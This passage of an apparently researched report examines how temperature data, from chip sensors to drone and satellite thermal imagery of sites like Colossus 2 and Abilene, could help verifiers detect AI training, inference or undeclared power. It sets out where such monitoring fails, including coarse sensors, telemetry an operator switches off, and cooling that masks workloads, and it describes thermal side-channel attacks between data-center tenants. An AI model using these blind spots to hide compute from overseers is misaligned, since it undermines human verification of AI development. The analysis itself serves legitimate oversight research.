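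The two time constants are round numbers for illustration, and real hardware has more than one. *Thermal Covert Channels on Multi-core Platforms* (2015) showed that programs on the same processor can communicate secretly through heat. According to *On Mitigation of Side-Channel Attacks in 3D ICs* (2017), such a channel carried up to 12.5 bits a second, or one bit every 80 milliseconds, so the silicon around a sensor must warm and cool measurably in about a tenth of a second. But Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues found in *Energon* (2025) that a data-center GPU was still getting warmer two minutes after it started work.

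So a fast, precise sensor inside the chip might detect the iteration cadence, but the standard NVIDIA monitoring tool reports temperature in whole degrees, which is too coarse for the 0.14°C swing in the example. Beyond the chip, the heat passes through coolant, pipes and heat exchangers. Each stage weakens the cycle, and the reduction factors roughly multiply. A stage with a 10-second time constant followed by one with a five-minute time constant would leave about 1/120,000 of a one-second cycle's amplitude.

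The delay in temperature changes should obscure agent experimentation less than it obscures ordinary training. The evaluations and reinforcement learning jobs in Athanor typically lasted long enough for temperatures to settle at a new level, even with a five-minute time constant. But any other series of jobs of similar length would produce the same steps in the temperature record.

### Temperature as a clue to the workload

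No published study appears to have separated training from inference by heat alone. In the closest test, Aaryan and Zhou (2026), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?*, ran eight workloads on a workstation as stand-ins for a self-driving car's computing. A classifier that used only temperature reached a macro-F1 of 0.726, compared with 0.709 for GPU power alone and 0.125 for guessing.

Temperature may have done so well because the programs produced different amounts of heat, and a difference in level remains measurable despite the delay. This wouldn't help much in telling training from inference, since the two can draw the same average power. A score of 0.726 also means frequent mistakes, even when nobody is disguising the work.

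Chaudhuri and colleagues recorded both temperature and power on an NVIDIA A40 while it ran inference with various models, taking seven readings a second for two minutes at a time. The temperature climbed in steps, and faster for larger models. A classifier given both traces identified a language model's family with 95% accuracy, but that figure doesn't show how much the temperature contributed.

Each of these recordings began with the GPU at 28°C. A GPU in a data center often still holds heat from work it did a few minutes earlier, which would distort the rise in temperature. Chaudhuri and colleagues argue that an attacker could skip the cooling period because a real service runs the same model continuously. But with the model running continuously, the temperature would settle, and the rate of warming would no longer help tell the models apart.

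Even the temperature hardware settles at may reveal little about its workload. In *Hot Pixels* (2023), different arithmetic operations on an Apple M1 chip's graphics processor mostly produced distinct temperature traces at first. Once the chip reached its thermal limit, it slowed down to avoid overheating, and nearly all the operations reached the same temperature. Data-center cooling can have a similar effect if fans and pumps speed up to hold the temperature constant, because extra heat then increases the flow of air or coolant instead of the temperature.

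Rahman and Tajdari's classifier for GPU telemetry, described in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used temperature as one of its nine signals. Temperature supplied 13 of the classifier's 166 features, including average temperature and its spread. The classifier checked power, memory and chip activity for repeating patterns, but not temperature. The paper doesn't report how accurate the classifier would have been without temperature.

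Temperature might also have weakened the safeguard in the classifier's second stage, which ignores absolute power levels. The paper's list of excluded features doesn't mention temperature. If the second stage still used average temperature, it would have had some of the information about power level that the designers meant to remove.

For security reasons, an honest operator may also turn off the temperature readings a verifier wants. Several customers can share one GPU, and each can read the temperature of the whole chip. After Chaudhuri and colleagues reported that this could expose another customer's model, NVIDIA replied that users with sensitive work should turn telemetry off.

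### Heat from neighboring servers

Heat can also reveal activity to someone with no access to the monitored machines. Many companies rent space for their own servers in shared data centers, where hot air from one rack can drift a few meters and enter another. *Exploiting a Thermal Side Channel for Power Attacks in Multi-Tenant Data Centers* (Islam, Ren and Wierman, 2017) studied whether a malicious customer could estimate its neighbors' power use from this air.

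The attacker in the study wants to overload the building's power supply by drawing maximum power when other users' demand is already high. The attacker can't infer total demand from one high temperature reading, because nearby racks warm the attacker's air more than distant ones do, so the attacker builds a model of how heat travels between racks. A Kalman filter, which corrects a running estimate with each new measurement, then uses the model and the incoming air temperature to estimate the neighbors' power use.

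In tests based on recorded power use, this method detected 54% of the moments when an attack could have worked, and 53% of the attacks launched with it were well timed. The method only had to predict high demand, which is easier than identifying a workload. It would probably work less well with liquid-cooled AI racks, which release less of their heat into the room.

A verifier allowed into the building could use better equipment, such as a thermal camera beside the rack. Kimpson and colleagues list this camera among the sensors that bypass the operator's chips and software, but they leave its study to future work. One camera might show which racks in a row are busy without a meter in each, and racks that warm up together may belong to the same job. Like other thermal sensors, it would be poor at detecting the iteration cadence.

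### Cooling equipment from above

Large AI data centers release so much heat that their cooling equipment is usually outside or on the roof, where drones and satellites can photograph it. Ordinary images show how much cooling a site has installed, and thermal images show which equipment is warm.

The research organization Epoch AI uses mostly ordinary images. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and fans, and estimate each unit's capacity from the specifications of hundreds of products. They then calculate

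computing power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies. Counting fans requires images in which each pixel covers 30 centimeters or less. At a Google site in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a capacity of 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit.

Other estimates are less precise. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the cooling model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. Misidentifying equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI's researchers first estimated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, far too much for its size, because they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The model doesn't work on Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside.

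Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* follows the growth of xAI's second Memphis site in images taken weeks or months apart. In September 2025, the researchers counted 121 chillers, enough to cool about 200 MW. By June 2026, they estimated that the cooling could support about 850 MW of computing and the power supply about 900 MW. Three companies were using the site: Anthropic, Cursor and its owner, SpaceXAI. A count of chillers can't show how they divided the chips or what each of them was running.

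Thermal images provide evidence of use as well as capacity. *Vulcan Weekly Research*, a report from SynMax, which sells such monitoring, describes drone flights over the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, in 2025. The heat exchangers of two 120 MW buildings were evenly warm. This shows that the machines inside were using power, but a hardware test or a scientific simulation would warm the exchangers too, so SynMax goes too far in calling it "definitive evidence of live AI workloads". SynMax attributes the heat to "training or inference" without trying to separate the two.

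Satellites can now take similar images, though with less detail. SatVu (2025), a British company, released a thermal image of a bitcoin mining site in Rockdale, Texas, with pixels 3.5 meters across. The image showed which rooftop chillers and transformers were active. The company names AI, cloud computing and cryptocurrency as causes of rising demand, but describes nothing in the image that would distinguish one from another.

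| Method | Detail | How often | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip temperature sensor | Whole degrees on one GPU | Once a second or faster | Long phases, starts and stops |
| Thermal drone | Individual heat exchangers or turbines | During a flight | Which equipment is running |
| SatVu satellite | 3.5-meter pixels | Daily; 10 to 20 times a day planned | Which parts of a site are active |
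| Ordinary satellite image | 30-centimeter pixels | Weeks or months apart at Colossus 2 | Installed cooling capacity |
| Landsat 8 | 100-meter thermal pixels | Every 16 days | At most, the warmth of a whole site |

UP42's catalog page *SatVu* offers thermal images from 2026 onward with daily coverage worldwide. One image a day could show that a site has started or stopped, but not the daily rise and fall of demand for inference. SatVu's *High resolution thermal data from space* describes plans for nine satellites that would pass over a site 10 to 20 times a day. That would be enough to record a daily cycle, but such a cycle is weak evidence of inference, partly because the cooling system also works harder in the afternoon heat.

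HAQAST (2025), a NASA-supported research team on health and air quality, has started to examine an Atlanta data center using free Landsat 8 images. Each Landsat thermal pixel covers about 800 times the area of a SatVu pixel, so a single one can mix heat from a roof, its chillers and the parking lot.

### Electricity that the meter misses

A comparison between heat and metered power could expose a source of electricity that the operator hasn't declared. Over a day or more, the energy stored in batteries and warm equipment changes little compared with the total, so

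heat removed ≈ electricity from the grid + electricity generated on site

If the grid meter records an average of 100 MW and the cooling system removes 150 MW of heat, about 50 MW must be coming from a source other than the grid.

The most accurate way to measure the heat is in the cooling water. The heat the water carries away equals its mass flow times its specific heat (4,186 joules per kilogram per degree) times its rise in temperature. Removing 100 MW with a 10°C rise takes about 2,400 kilograms of water per second. An error of 0.2°C in the measured rise would change the result by 2 MW, enough to power about 2,000 of the chips in the 100 MW example. This check could therefore reveal a hidden power plant but not a few hidden racks. The verifier would need its own sensors on the pipes and would have to account for any heat lost through the air.

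Estimates from outside the site are much rougher. Cooling equipment may have spare capacity, and the temperature of a surface doesn't directly show how much heat is leaving it. Cooling towers make the heat harder to estimate because they release much of it by evaporating water, so they can stay fairly cool while removing many megawatts.

Thermal images have been more useful for finding generators. xAI powered its first Memphis site partly with gas turbines. Local officials said 15 were operating, but thermal images from the spring of 2025 showed nearly all 35 running, according to *Musk's xAI explores another massive methane gas turbine installation* (2025) by the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group that opposed the turbines. *'A different set of rules'*, an investigation by the news organization Floodlight, also reports that the images showed more than 30 in operation.

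Floodlight later flew a thermal drone over turbines that xAI had installed in Southaven, Mississippi, to power Colossus 2. The US Environmental Protection Agency had said on January 15, 2026, that such turbines need permits. Nearly two weeks later, at least 15 were still running (DroneXL, 2026). The Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities* gives the total as 27 turbines and nearly 500 MW. If the 15 were of average size and ran at full output, they produced about 275 MW. If that power went straight to the data center, a meter on the center's grid connection would not have measured any of it.
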